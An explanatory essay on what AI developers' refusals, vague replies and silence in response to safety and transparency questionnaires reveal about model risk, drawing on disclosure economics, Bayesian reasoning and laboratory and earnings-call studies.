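# Non-answers from AI developers as evidence of model risk

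## Structured questions to AI developers and what counts as a non-answer

Organisations that buy, study or regulate artificial intelligence often send written questions to developers, the companies that train AI models. They ask what data went into a model, who tested it, how often it makes mistakes and what the company does when something goes wrong. Structured questioning means sending the same written questions to one or more developers so that readers can compare the answers. Many responses are non-answers, meaning that the developer refuses, writes in generalities, promises details later or sends nothing. The recipient then has to decide what, if anything, they can infer from a non-answer about model risk, the chance that a model causes harm through errors, misuse or unintended behaviour.

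The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked AI developers whether independent organisations had tested their latest model for dangerous capabilities before release and, if so, which ones and for what. It published the replies in July 2025. OpenAI named the US and UK governments' AI institutes and three private testing groups, and said what each had looked at. METR measured how well the model could act on its own, Pattern Labs its skill at cyberattacks, and Apollo Research its capacity for scheming and deception. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, also ticked "yes". It then wrote that it intended to share its model with certain independent organisations but preferred "not to disclose their identities".

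Readers can use OpenAI's list to look for the testers' own accounts. METR went on to publish a report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5, and wrote in it that the company's review had not changed its conclusions, as OpenAI pointed out in its reply for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Readers cannot follow up Zhipu's organisations in this way because they are unnamed, and the phrase "we intend to share" leaves open whether any testing had happened by then. xAI ticked "no" to the same question, which is an unflattering but complete answer.

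### Four ways of asking

Questioners have four main instruments, and these differ mostly in what happens to a company that keeps quiet.

A buyer sends a procurement questionnaire before signing a contract. The *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), a nine-page example from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, covers products whose generative AI features the user cannot switch off. The seller answers each question with yes, no or not applicable, and must explain every "not applicable". A seller with no model card (a short document on what a model does and how it performed in tests) must give the reason. The buyer can enforce these questions only by refusing to buy, and that threat is weak if the buyer is small or all the seller's competitors leave the same questions blank.

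Survey researchers have no contract to offer or withhold. The Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to nine developers on 20 April 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and five replied. The institute uses publicity as leverage. It publishes the replies and includes participation among the indicators it shows its expert graders, so a developer that doesn't reply loses some reputation and possibly part of its grade. But publication also gives companies an innocent reason to withhold information. In an earlier round, the Future of Life Institute (2025) told them not to share confidential information because it planned to publish every response in full.

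Regulators' information requests are backed by statute. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that fail to supply it or that mislead. Regulators can usually receive trade secrets without publishing them, so developers have much less excuse to withhold answers as confidential than they do in a public survey. A company that doesn't reply, or replies poorly, can also lose access to a whole market. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after finding its reply insufficient.

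Legislators can write a standing disclosure duty into law, so that every developer within the law's scope has to answer a question without being asked. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all contain a version of the question that OpenAI and Zhipu answered so differently. The Future of Life Institute summarises these laws as requiring a large developer that releases a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that publishes nothing is then in breach. On its face, though, this duty requires less than OpenAI volunteered in 2025, since a developer might meet it without naming the evaluators.

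### Sorting the responses

*What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) describes how David Larcker, an accounting professor at Stanford, and two colleagues classified spoken non-answers using nearly 1,800 replies from managers on earnings calls. They distinguished refusals, statements of inability ("I don't have that information right now") and offers to talk after the call. Their software could not detect replies that changed the subject. Written questions need more categories, because a company can also not reply or paste in text that would suit any question.

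| Response | What the questioner receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything asked for, flattering or not | xAI, July 2025: no outside testing before release |
| Partial or generic answer | Some of it, or text that would fit almost any company | xAI, December 2025: "yes" to outside testing, with no tester named |
| Refusal with a reason | A ground for withholding the information | Zhipu, July 2025: details of safety teams are confidential |
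| Stated inability | A statement that the respondent does not have the information | A software seller that has never seen the training data of the model it licenses |
| Deferral | A promise of information later | Google DeepMind, December 2025: more detail on its testing programme "in future" |
| Silence | Nothing | DeepSeek and Mistral, 2026: no survey response |
| False answer | Information that is untrue | A "yes" from a developer that commissioned no tests |

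These labels fit single replies better than they fit companies, because a company's answer can change from one survey to the next. In three successive surveys, Zhipu answered a question about outside testing by first withholding the testers' names, then naming one (a research academy under China's industry ministry, for "general safety issues"), then ticking "no". xAI first answered "no", then "yes" without explanation, then gave no answer. Neither company contradicted itself, since the question was about its newest model at the time.

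A company can also be open on one question and vague on the next. In the same July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked for the name, mission and headcount of each technical safety team. xAI listed two teams, one of three people and one of a single person. OpenAI, which had said the most about its testers, wrote that it had "multiple teams across safety research" and gave neither names nor numbers. xAI's fuller answer revealed how few people it had on the work, while OpenAI's gave little that could embarrass it, so a grader who rewards good news over complete replies will teach developers to be vague.

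Generic answers are the hardest non-answers to spot because they are often long and polite. In 2026 the institute asked how independent each outside tester was of the developer. OpenAI named the testers in its reply. It said the US and UK government institutes and METR had no financial ties to it, but listed Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. A reader can compare the two lists to see where financial ties may be a concern. Google DeepMind replied that it vets every tester through due diligence to ensure independence, and that payment never depends on the findings. That may well be true, but it does not help a reader judge whether one tester is more independent than another.

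Some apparent non-answers result from how the questioner reads or records a reply. In December 2025, Anthropic replied by referring readers to its system cards, the long technical reports published with its models. This was an answer, because the cards contained the information, but readers had to make the comparisons themselves. Google DeepMind named three outside testers in its survey response that season, yet the grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes its testers as "not named individually". The sheet lists only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which could mean that a company ran no outside tests or that it ran them without disclosing them.

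Silence and refusal also need separate entries, because a refusal at least shows that someone read the question. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an academic scoring of how much developers disclose, contacted 23 developers. Seven developers, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part, and Zhipu and Stability AI never responded. Yet Zhipu completed the Future of Life Institute's survey twice that year, so its silence towards one group of researchers did not reflect a general policy of secrecy. Silence can also be temporary. The Future of Life Institute (2025) received no reply from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind or Meta in July 2025, but all except DeepSeek had replied by the following summer.

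Unlike a non-answer, a false answer hides from the questioner that information is missing, so she has no reason to ask again, look for other evidence or take her business elsewhere. Pressure to reply discourages silence, but it doesn't prevent false answers and may produce more of them, because a company that has to write something can write something untrue. Checking the answers helps, but the Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year and hand over unredacted versions of whatever they publish under the act.

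### What a non-answer might indicate

The most alarming possible explanation for a non-answer is that the model is dangerous. The developer may have run the tests, disliked the results and withheld them. Economic theory gives a reason to suspect this, because a company with good results would gain by showing them.

A non-answer may instead be a sign that the developer is poorly run. Perhaps nobody kept the records, or nobody has the authority to reply. Such a company is more likely to overlook a serious defect, but its current model may still be harmless. A well-run company may also release a dangerous model and document it carefully.

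The model may also be sound and the developer competent, with the non-answer harming only the person who asked. A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, then lacks the information it needs to judge that use.

These three are difficult to tell apart from outside. The Future of Life Institute lists this among the limitations of its index, because companies control what they disclose and its researchers struggle to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. eWeek, a trade publication, says in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* that even a strong disclosure score does not show how a model will behave in a specific deployment.

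A buyer does not always need to know which of the three it faces. Suppose a city housing office wants software that drafts 10,000 letters a year telling tenants how much rent they owe. It asks the seller how often a draft contains a wrong sum, and the seller declines to answer on grounds of confidentiality. If one letter in 10,000 is wrong, occasional spot checks will do. If one in 100 is wrong, a hundred tenants a year will receive a false demand unless staff check every letter, which takes 500 hours at three minutes a letter. Without the error rate, the office can neither budget for checking nor defend its choice to a tenant who complains. A rival product with a documented error rate of one in 1,000 is the more sensible purchase, even though the office has no evidence that the first product is worse, and it might be better.

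### When the seller does not know

The housing office's question may have gone to a company that could not answer it. Most organisations buy from a vendor rather than the developer. The vendor licenses a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which many products run), adds its own data, instructions and filters, and sells the result. A question about training data therefore has to go from deployer to vendor to developer, and the answer has to come back. The vendor may never pass the question on, or the developer may refuse to answer the vendor, as it would anyone else.

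Contracts often don't close this gap. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, a note for the law firm's corporate clients, warns that a vendor may promise that its own tool complies with the law but decline to promise the same for the underlying foundation model. The vendor may also disclaim responsibility for errors that come from the model, and the customer's right to audit the vendor often doesn't extend to the model's developer. As a fallback, the note recommends that the customer get the vendor to make a good-faith effort to enforce its own audit rights, or at least to pass on whatever reports and attestations the developer makes available. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists as an open question of AI governance whether the companies that develop these systems or the customers that buy them should bear responsibility.

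A developer can also know a great deal about its model but very little about how a particular customer uses it. In June 2026, interviewers pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's possible role in a strike during the US campaign against Iran. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

So the significance of a vendor saying it cannot answer depends on the vendor and the question. The ACLU asks vendors without a model card who developed the system and each of its components, so that the buyer at least knows whom to ask next. A vendor that cannot describe the training data of a model it licenses is probably telling the truth, and its reply is little evidence about the model. But the vendor could measure the error rate of its own finished product by running a few thousand test letters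 and counting the wrong sums. If it has no figure, that suggests to the housing office that the vendor has not tested its product properly.

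## What economic theory says silence reveals

The housing office's suspicion of a vendor that gives no error rate is an informal version of an argument economists worked out around 1980. They reached the stronger conclusion that, under certain conditions, every seller except the worst will choose to answer, so buyers can safely treat a silent seller as the worst. Economists call this unraveling. But AI developers often don't meet these conditions, and each unmet condition can give a company with a sound model a reason to stay silent.

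### How unraveling works

Suppose an outside laboratory has graded five developers' models for safety, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with one model at each grade. Each developer can publish its grade or stay silent, but it cannot fake a grade. Buyers pay more for a higher grade. If a developer is silent, buyers pay for its model according to the average grade of all the silent developers' models.

If all five developers stay silent, buyers expect a grade of 3 from each. The developers with grades of 4 and 5 then publish to get a better price. That lowers the average grade among those still silent, so the one with the highest remaining grade has a reason to publish too.

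| Grades of the silent developers | Grade buyers expect from a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Buyers can work out how these rounds end without watching them happen. If two developers with different grades both stayed silent, buyers would pay them the same price, somewhere between what the two models are worth. The better developer would earn less than it could by publishing, so it would not have stayed silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses this argument to show that even a monopolist that buyers have never dealt with cannot mislead them by staying silent.

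Grossman illustrates this with a sealed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not lie, but may be vague. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so. The buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. The same reasoning applies to partial answers from AI developers. When xAI ticked "yes" to outside testing in December 2025 and named no tester, a reader following Grossman would have assumed the least impressive arrangement that made the "yes" true.

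Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with many pieces of data about a product, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". If the buyer can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports his most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the weakest one reported. Similarly, if a developer ran 40 comparable safety tests and published ten, a reader who knows there were 40 should assume that the other 30 went no better than the worst of the ten. Milgrom points out that his main result depends on buyers being able to detect when a seller is withholding information.

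Unraveling therefore requires that buyers can verify answers, that answering puts little burden on the seller, that everyone knows the seller has the information, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Markets often fall short of full disclosure even when the information is simple. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, note that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until the law required it, and that many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

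### Answers that nobody can check

A diamond seller can state a stone's weight and promise a refund if an independent party finds it lighter. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient cannot check the claim, partly because "best" has no definite meaning. The patient might also need four years of medical training to understand the doctor's real expertise.

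Questions to AI developers differ in how easily their answers can be checked. If a developer names the organisation that tested a model before release, that organisation can confirm or deny it. But any developer can answer "yes" to "Is your model safe?", so a good developer gains little by doing so, and a buyer learns little from either a "yes" or a refusal.

Grossman shows that a seller that cannot prove its product's quality can offer a warranty in place of proof, provided both sides can see whether the product failed. A full warranty compensates the buyer for the whole loss, so she is equally well off whether the product is good or bad. If a seller insists on covering less, she should suspect that it expects to profit at her expense. The housing office could ask its vendor to pay for every letter with a wrong sum. A vendor that knew its software made very few errors could agree at little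 cost, even if it could tell the office nothing about how the underlying model worked.

Grossman's basic proof assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure, but AI deployers usually can. If the housing office gives the software out-of-date rent records, the letters will be wrong even if the software works properly. A careful vendor therefore has an innocent reason to refuse full cover, although it could still offer to pay for errors in letters drafted from correct records.

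### When answering is expensive

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, added a fixed cost of disclosure in 1983. The seller then answers only if the better price it can get is worth more than the cost. In a set of Stanford lecture slides, Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition as

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

where x is quality, c is the cost and T is the threshold above which sellers disclose. On the left is what a seller exactly at the threshold keeps if it discloses. On the right is the average quality of the sellers below the threshold, which is what buyers will pay a silent one. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average below T is T/2, and so T = 2c.

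The cost of answering matters only relative to what a good answer would earn. Suppose a developer would earn $10,000 more from a small buyer if the buyer thought the developer's model was the best possible rather than the worst. If the buyer's questionnaire takes $2,000 of staff time, c is 0.2. Developers with quality below 0.4 do not reply, and their average quality is 0.2. If the questionnaire takes $5,000 of staff time, c is 0.5 and nobody replies, so the buyer can infer nothing from silence. If a government department sends the same $5,000 questionnaire but the difference in earnings is $1 million, only the worst 1% of developers will ignore it. The small buyer and the department could therefore be right to draw different conclusions from identical refusals by the same company.

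Answering can also harm a developer because competitors read the answers. Smith distinguishes news that discourages rivals, such as a technical lead, from news that attracts them, such as strong demand for a product they could also sell. A developer will publish a record test score but may want to hide the method that produced it. Disclosure may therefore do the most harm to the companies with the best methods. Smith cites a 1990 analysis by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can provoke a damaging response from another party. In that analysis, firms sometimes disclose only middling news, so the silent firms include some of the best as well as the worst.

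A company may also refuse all questionnaires as a matter of policy, and Smith explains why this could be sensible. Averaged over good and bad results, disclosure does not raise the price a firm receives, because its gains from revealing good news are offset by the lower price buyers pay when it stays silent. Because the firm also pays a cost each time it discloses, it would be better off if it could commit to never disclosing. If a developer adopts such a policy before it sees any test results, its refusal reveals nothing about those results. But a developer with good results will be strongly tempted to make an exception, and if it publishes its favorable safety scores, it cannot credibly blame a policy for the missing ones.

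### When the seller may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not help competitors, such as forecasts of annual earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot be sure the manager has the information, and a manager who lacks it cannot prove that. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Investors cannot tell whether a quiet company is ignorant or hiding bad news, and companies with bad news take advantage of this uncertainty by staying quiet.

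A worked case shows how much this changes. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller knows its quality with probability p, disclosure is free, and nobody can lie. Sellers that know their quality disclose it if it is above a threshold T. The silent sellers are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − p of all sellers do not know, and their average quality is 1/2. A share pT know and are hiding a poor result, and their average is T/2. The average across all the silent sellers is

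[(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

A seller exactly at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal T. Solving for T gives

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and 75 of every 100 sellers know their own. The 50 whose quality is above 1/3 disclose it, and the other 25 hide it. The 25 who don't know their quality also stay silent. The average quality of the 50 silent sellers is 1/3, which is below the market average of 1/2 but well above the zero that unraveling predicts. A buyer who assumed the worst about every silent seller would turn away many decent products.

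| Sellers that know their quality | Threshold, which is also the average quality of silent sellers | Sellers that stay silent | Silent sellers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When a few sellers really do lack the information, many more can conceal it by staying silent. If one seller in 100 lacks it, ten in 100 stay silent, and nine of those ten are hiding something. A buyer should therefore consider whether a particular seller could plausibly not know. A vendor asked about the training data of a model it licenses is unlikely to know, but a developer asked whether it tested its own model almost certainly does.

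The longer a developer has had to test a model, the more likely it is to have results. Smith suggests drug trials as an example of where Dye's argument applies, because outsiders do not know when the results will arrive. Tests on a new AI model are similar. A developer that says in the week of release that it has no results yet may be telling the truth, but the same reply a year later is hard to believe. Outsiders can also learn from what is disclosed later. Jung and Kwon describe investors who learn bad news from another source, after which management releases figures showing that matters are less serious than feared. Management must have had those figures already. Similarly, if a developer answers a critic's damaging test by publishing its own milder result from months earlier, readers learn that it had been withholding that result.

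### Choosing not to find out

In Dye's analysis, a seller's ignorance is a matter of luck, but sellers can also choose not to know. Jin and colleagues cite *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), in which sellers may decide not to gather data on quality so that nobody can later demand that they disclose it. A developer that has never measured how readily its model helps with cyberattacks can truthfully say that it has no figures. A buyer learns nothing from this about whether the model is dangerous, since the developer doesn't know either. But the buyer does have a reason to doubt how well the company is run, particularly if the test is cheap and its competitors all carry it out.

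Sellers that test their products can choose an easy test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study sellers that start out uninformed and choose what to test and reveal. They conclude that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could give buyers better information by raising the standard. A developer whose model has passed a safety test that the developer chose has shown only that the model is above the pass mark, which may be low.

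A developer with good results may also stay silent to avoid future questions. Jin and colleagues describe a 2011 argument by Michael Grubb that a seller may withhold favourable information now because disclosing it would make a later silence harder to explain. This is a realistic worry for AI developers because they release new models often. If a company publishes an excellent result for one model, it gives people a reason to ask for the same figure for the next. Such silence is compatible with a safe current model, but it suggests that the developer isn't confident about its future ones.

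### Sellers that do not need to prove themselves

Very strong sellers sometimes stay silent because answering would make them look ordinary. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) calls this countersignalling and illustrates it with a job interview. Weak, middling and strong applicants are worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer, and the weak and strong are equally common. The middling and strong applicants have good school grades. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who always praises the strong, never praises the weak and praises half of the middling.

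Suppose the interviewer believes that only middling applicants mention their grades. A middling applicant who mentions them is valued at 700. One who keeps quiet is equally likely to be taken for a strong applicant or a weak one and is valued at 650 on average, so speaking up is better. A strong applicant can rely on a former boss's praise, and is valued at 900 for keeping quiet but only 700 for mentioning grades. The strong and the weak therefore both stay silent, for opposite reasons, and the interviewer uses the boss's reference to tell them apart.

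*False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) extends the idea to truthful disclosures that cost nothing. When most restaurants in Los Angeles had an A for hygiene, the weakest of the A restaurants had the most to gain from displaying it, so customers might have taken a display as a sign of insecurity. The paper also reports that economics professors in California's public universities were less likely to use a title in voicemail greetings and course outlines if their department had a doctoral programme, where a PhD is unremarkable.

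A leading developer might ignore an easy questionnaire for the same reason. If nearly every company can truthfully say that it has a safety policy, saying so impresses nobody. This explanation works only if the buyer has other good evidence about the model, like the former boss's reference. A city housing office rarely has such evidence, so it cannot distinguish a confident developer from one with something to hide, and a developer that wanted its business would know this. A famous name is not enough, because a company can be well known for its products even if nobody outside it knows how safe its latest model is.

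### Fear of lawsuits

Legal risk can make silence a good sign. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study companies that face penalties for concealing bad news. They mention GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a case that included withholding information about a diabetes drug's heart risks. In their analysis, only good news is costly to announce, and a company that hides bad news faces an expensive lawsuit if the news comes out anyway.

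Investors therefore expect companies in trouble to disclose their problems some of the time, so they view a silent company more favourably than they otherwise would. Healthy companies can then avoid the cost of announcing that they are healthy. But silence cannot prove that a company is healthy, because if it did, every company in trouble would stay silent too.

An AI developer's silence can be a good sign where the law punishes concealment and someone, such as a whistle-blower, is likely to discover it. If a developer must report serious accidents and faces large fines for hiding them, an absence of reports is mildly reassuring. A developer that ignores a voluntary survey risks no such fine, so its silence is not reassuring in the same way.

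Developers may also fear a different legal risk, that opponents will use their answers against them in court. This risk works like Verrecchia's cost of disclosure. It falls on innocent companies as well as guilty ones, because even a blameless account of how a developer gathered its training data gives the other side details to dispute. The risk is probably greater for a developer that broke the law, so silence is still some evidence of wrongdoing. But the wrongdoing would be an infringement of copyright or privacy, and the model could still be reliable and hard to misuse.

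### When buyers are too trusting

The last condition is that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and in Jin and colleagues' laboratory tests they were not suspicious enough. Naive buyers change what silence means for everyone else. If most buyers in the example of five graded developers always expect a grade of 3 from a silent one, the developers with grades of 1 and 2 will both hide their certificates, and unraveling stops there. A more careful buyer should then expect 1.5 from a silent developer, which is half the naive estimate but still better than the worst possible grade.

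### Guilty and innocent reasons for silence

These exceptions suggest possible motives for a developer's failure to answer. The developer may be hiding something that would lower the buyer's opinion, or it may have a reason for silence that a company with an excellent model could equally well have.

| Reason for silence | Guilty or innocent | What a buyer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The results were bad | Guilty | The model is more likely to be dangerous |
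| The seller avoided testing so that it would have nothing to report | Guilty | The company is careless, and nobody knows how risky the model is |
| The results were mediocre and few buyers penalise silence | Guilty | The model is probably below average |
| Answering now would make a later silence awkward | Mixed | The company is unsure of its future results |
| Opponents could use the answer in court | Mixed | The company has a legal problem, perhaps unrelated to safety |
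| The seller does not have the information | Innocent, unless it ought to have it | Little about the model |
| The answer would help competitors | Innocent | Little, and the method may be a good one |
| A reply costs more than the buyer's business is worth | Innocent | Little, except that the buyer has no leverage |
| The seller refuses all such requests | Innocent, if it makes no exceptions | Little |
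| Other evidence already shows the seller's strength | Innocent | Possibly good news, if the buyer has that evidence |

A buyer can rarely tell why a particular company refused to answer, and the company may have several motives at once. The buyer can still estimate how much a refusal should count by considering how often each kind of company would refuse.

### How much a refusal should change a buyer's estimate

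Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Applying it to a refusal requires the base rate (the share of all developers that are risky) and the likelihood ratio (how many times as often risky developers refuse to answer as safe ones do). The rule is easiest to apply to odds, because the odds that a developer is risky after it refuses are the odds before the refusal multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

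In a hypothetical market of 100 developers, 20 are risky, and 60% of the risky developers and 30% of the safe ones refuse to answer a certain question. That means 12 risky developers and 24 safe ones refuse, so a developer that refuses has a 12 in 36, or 33%, chance of being risky. Risky developers are twice as likely to refuse (a likelihood ratio of 2), so a refusal doubles a buyer's estimate of the odds that a developer is risky, from 1:4 to 1:2. This is a considerable increase, but two-thirds of the developers that refuse are still safe.

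Now suppose hardly any developers answer the question, with 90% of the risky ones and 80% of the safe ones refusing. That gives 18 risky refusers and 64 safe ones, so a refusal raises the probability that a developer is risky from 20% to only 22%. Risky developers refuse more often than in the first case, but a refusal is much weaker evidence of risk because safe developers refuse nearly as often.

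A reply is also evidence. In the second market, only two risky developers and 16 safe ones reply, so a developer that replies has an 11% chance of being risky, down from 20%. When nearly all developers refuse to answer, a buyer learns more from a reply than from a refusal.

The same calculation works for Dye's market when p is 0.75. Sellers with quality below 1/3 always stay silent, either because they don't know their quality or because they are hiding it. Better sellers stay silent only if they don't know their quality, which happens 25% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and silence raises the probability that a seller is in the bottom third from 33% to 67%. In perfect unraveling, no seller above the bottom grade stays silent, so the ratio is infinite and silence proves that a seller has the bottom grade.

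Buyers should be careful about combining refusals, because several may share one cause. If a developer in the first market refuses two such questions for unrelated reasons, the buyer can multiply by 2 twice, and the probability of risk reaches 50%. But if the company's lawyers have told staff to ignore all questionnaires, the second refusal adds nothing to the first, and even twenty blank answers on one form may amount to a single piece of evidence.

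### Which questions about AI meet the conditions

A developer asked whether a named outside organisation ran a particular test before release knows the answer and can give it in one sentence. The tester can contradict a false claim, and competitors learn almost nothing useful from the reply. A safe developer therefore has little reason to refuse, so a refusal should count heavily. Zhipu's decision in July 2025 not to disclose its testers' identities was suspicious for this reason, although the testers may have asked for confidentiality. The decision most naturally suggests that no test had taken place or that the names would not have impressed readers. This inference concerns only the testing, and the model itself may still have been safe.

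Silence about the detailed results of such a test is harder to interpret. The developer has the results, but a full account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could be useful to criminals, so even a responsible company has a reason to withhold it. That reason doesn't apply to a short summary of whether the model crossed a stated threshold, so refusing to give one is more worrying.

The error rate of a finished product meets the conditions if the vendor could measure it cheaply. If the housing office's vendor has no figure, it has chosen not to know the rate, which is the kind of choice Matthews and Postlewaite describe.

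A question about training data that is the subject of a lawsuit meets almost none of these conditions. An answer could help the other side in court and show competitors how the developer built its model. The developer may not have a complete record of what it collected, and outsiders would struggle to check its answer. Safe and risky developers both have strong reasons to refuse, so the question is close to the 90% and 80% market. A deployer worried about copyright claims would learn more by asking the developer to promise to pay for any that arise. As with Grossman's warranties, both sides can see whether a claim succeeds, and the promise is cheaper for a developer that knows its data is sound.

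## What experiments and company earnings calls show about non-answers

The refusal rates in the hypothetical market of 100 developers were illustrations. Measured rates come from laboratory experiments and from earnings calls, the telephone conferences in which managers of listed companies present their results and take analysts' questions. This research is about secret numbers, job applicants and company profits rather than AI, but it shows how often people with bad news keep quiet and how well others interpret their silence. The results differ from the theory on both points.

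### A game with no innocent reason for silence

Jin and colleagues had 324 people, most of them undergraduates, play 45 rounds of a disclosure game in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round a computer paired the players at random and showed one of each pair, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, saw either the number or a blank and then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guesses were to the number, while senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. Everyone knew the rules, so a receiver who saw a blank knew that the sender had chosen not to report the number.

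Senders always had the information, reporting it cost nothing, and they faced no competitors or courts. Unraveling should therefore be at least as likely here as anywhere else. Every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and every receiver should guess 1 after a blank.

| Secret number | Senders who reported it | Share of all blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 51% |
| 2 | 44% | 32% |
| 3 | 81% | 10% |
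| 4 | 94% | 3% |
| 5 | 95% | 3% |

Senders with a 4 or 5 behaved almost as the theory predicts, but more than half of those with a 2 stayed silent. Silence was still strong evidence of a low number, because senders with a 1 or 2 stayed silent 72% of the time and senders with a 3, 4 or 5 only 10% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 7. Silence therefore raised the probability of a 1 or 2 from 40% to 83%. But when senders stayed silent, their number was above 1 nearly half the time, so a receiver who always assumed a 1 would have been too suspicious.

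In practice, receivers were not suspicious enough. In all three versions of the game that Jin and colleagues ran, the average guess after a blank was higher than the average number withheld.

| Version of the game | Average guess after a blank | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Players keep one role, no feedback | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| Players change roles, no feedback | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| Players change roles, feedback after every round | 1.90 | 1.68 |

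Hiding a 2 was therefore sensible. In the sessions without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.2 on average whether the sender reported a 2 or left a blank, so the sender lost nothing by hiding it. Senders understood this, as those who had played only that role later estimated the average guess after a blank at 2.27, which was almost exactly right.

Receivers understood senders less well. In the sessions without feedback, they thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when senders had actually reported over 40%, and they also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. Someone who believes that people with middling news usually withhold it will not find silence very worrying.

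### What cured the mistake and what did not

In the feedback sessions, Jin and colleagues told both players the secret number after each round. Receivers who learned they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time. Over the last 15 rounds, their average guess after a blank was 1.50, while the numbers behind those blanks averaged 1.46. Senders also adapted, and in the final five rounds two-thirds of those with a 2 and all of those with a 3 reported their number.

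Other kinds of help made little difference. Receivers did about as badly on an extra decision at ten times the usual stakes. Many had hidden low numbers when they played as senders, but they still guessed too high when someone else did the same. Jin and colleagues also showed some players how many times senders in their session had reported or hidden each number. Players could have worked out the right guess from this, but their guesses didn't improve. Kindness towards senders probably doesn't explain the high guesses, because 26 people at New York University guessed again when no sender stood to gain, and their guesses were no lower.

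Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive each receiver was, and most estimates fell near one extreme or the other. The average guess of 2.2 therefore combines guesses from some people who interpreted silence correctly and others who ignored it.

Jin and colleagues expect unraveling to work best when buyers discover a product's quality at once, as with the crunchiness of cereal. They are more doubtful about the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. An AI model's rare errors are more like the kitchen's cleanliness. If the housing office buys from a vendor that gave no error rate, it will learn the rate only by checking letters, and it will never learn the rates of the vendors it turned away, so it has little chance of learning from experience how to interpret a refusal. Experience with other products may not help much either. Jin and colleagues mention a 2018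 experiment by Li and Schipper in which people had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to another.

### Harsh judgements of people who withhold

In everyday settings people can judge silence much more severely. Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information* describes experiments that Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton published in 2016. In one, participants chose between two potential dates who had filled in a questionnaire about bad behaviour, such as stealing or hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. One had answered all five questions. The other had given the same answer to three and ticked "Choose not to answer" for the other two. Almost 80% of participants preferred the first person, and the preference held even when that person admitted to doing these things frequently.

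In another experiment, a job application asked for the applicant's lowest ever grade in a final exam. One applicant admitted to an F and the other chose not to answer. The second could not have done worse than an F and might have done much better, yet 89% of participants preferred to hire the first.

This choice makes no sense as a judgement about grades, but participants said they found the first applicant more trustworthy, so they were treating the blank as evidence of character. A buyer of AI could likewise prefer a developer that published a failing test score to one that refused to give a result. It is reasonable to trust the second developer less, but it would be a mistake to conclude that its model must be worse.

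Participants also judged people less favourably for blanks that were not their fault. In some questionnaires about good deeds, such as giving blood, a computer error had supposedly removed some of the answers. Participants were somewhat warmer towards these people than towards those who had refused to answer, but they still preferred people with complete forms. That preference can be fair, and the housing office has the same reason to prefer a product with a documented error rate, regardless of why the other vendor did not provide one.

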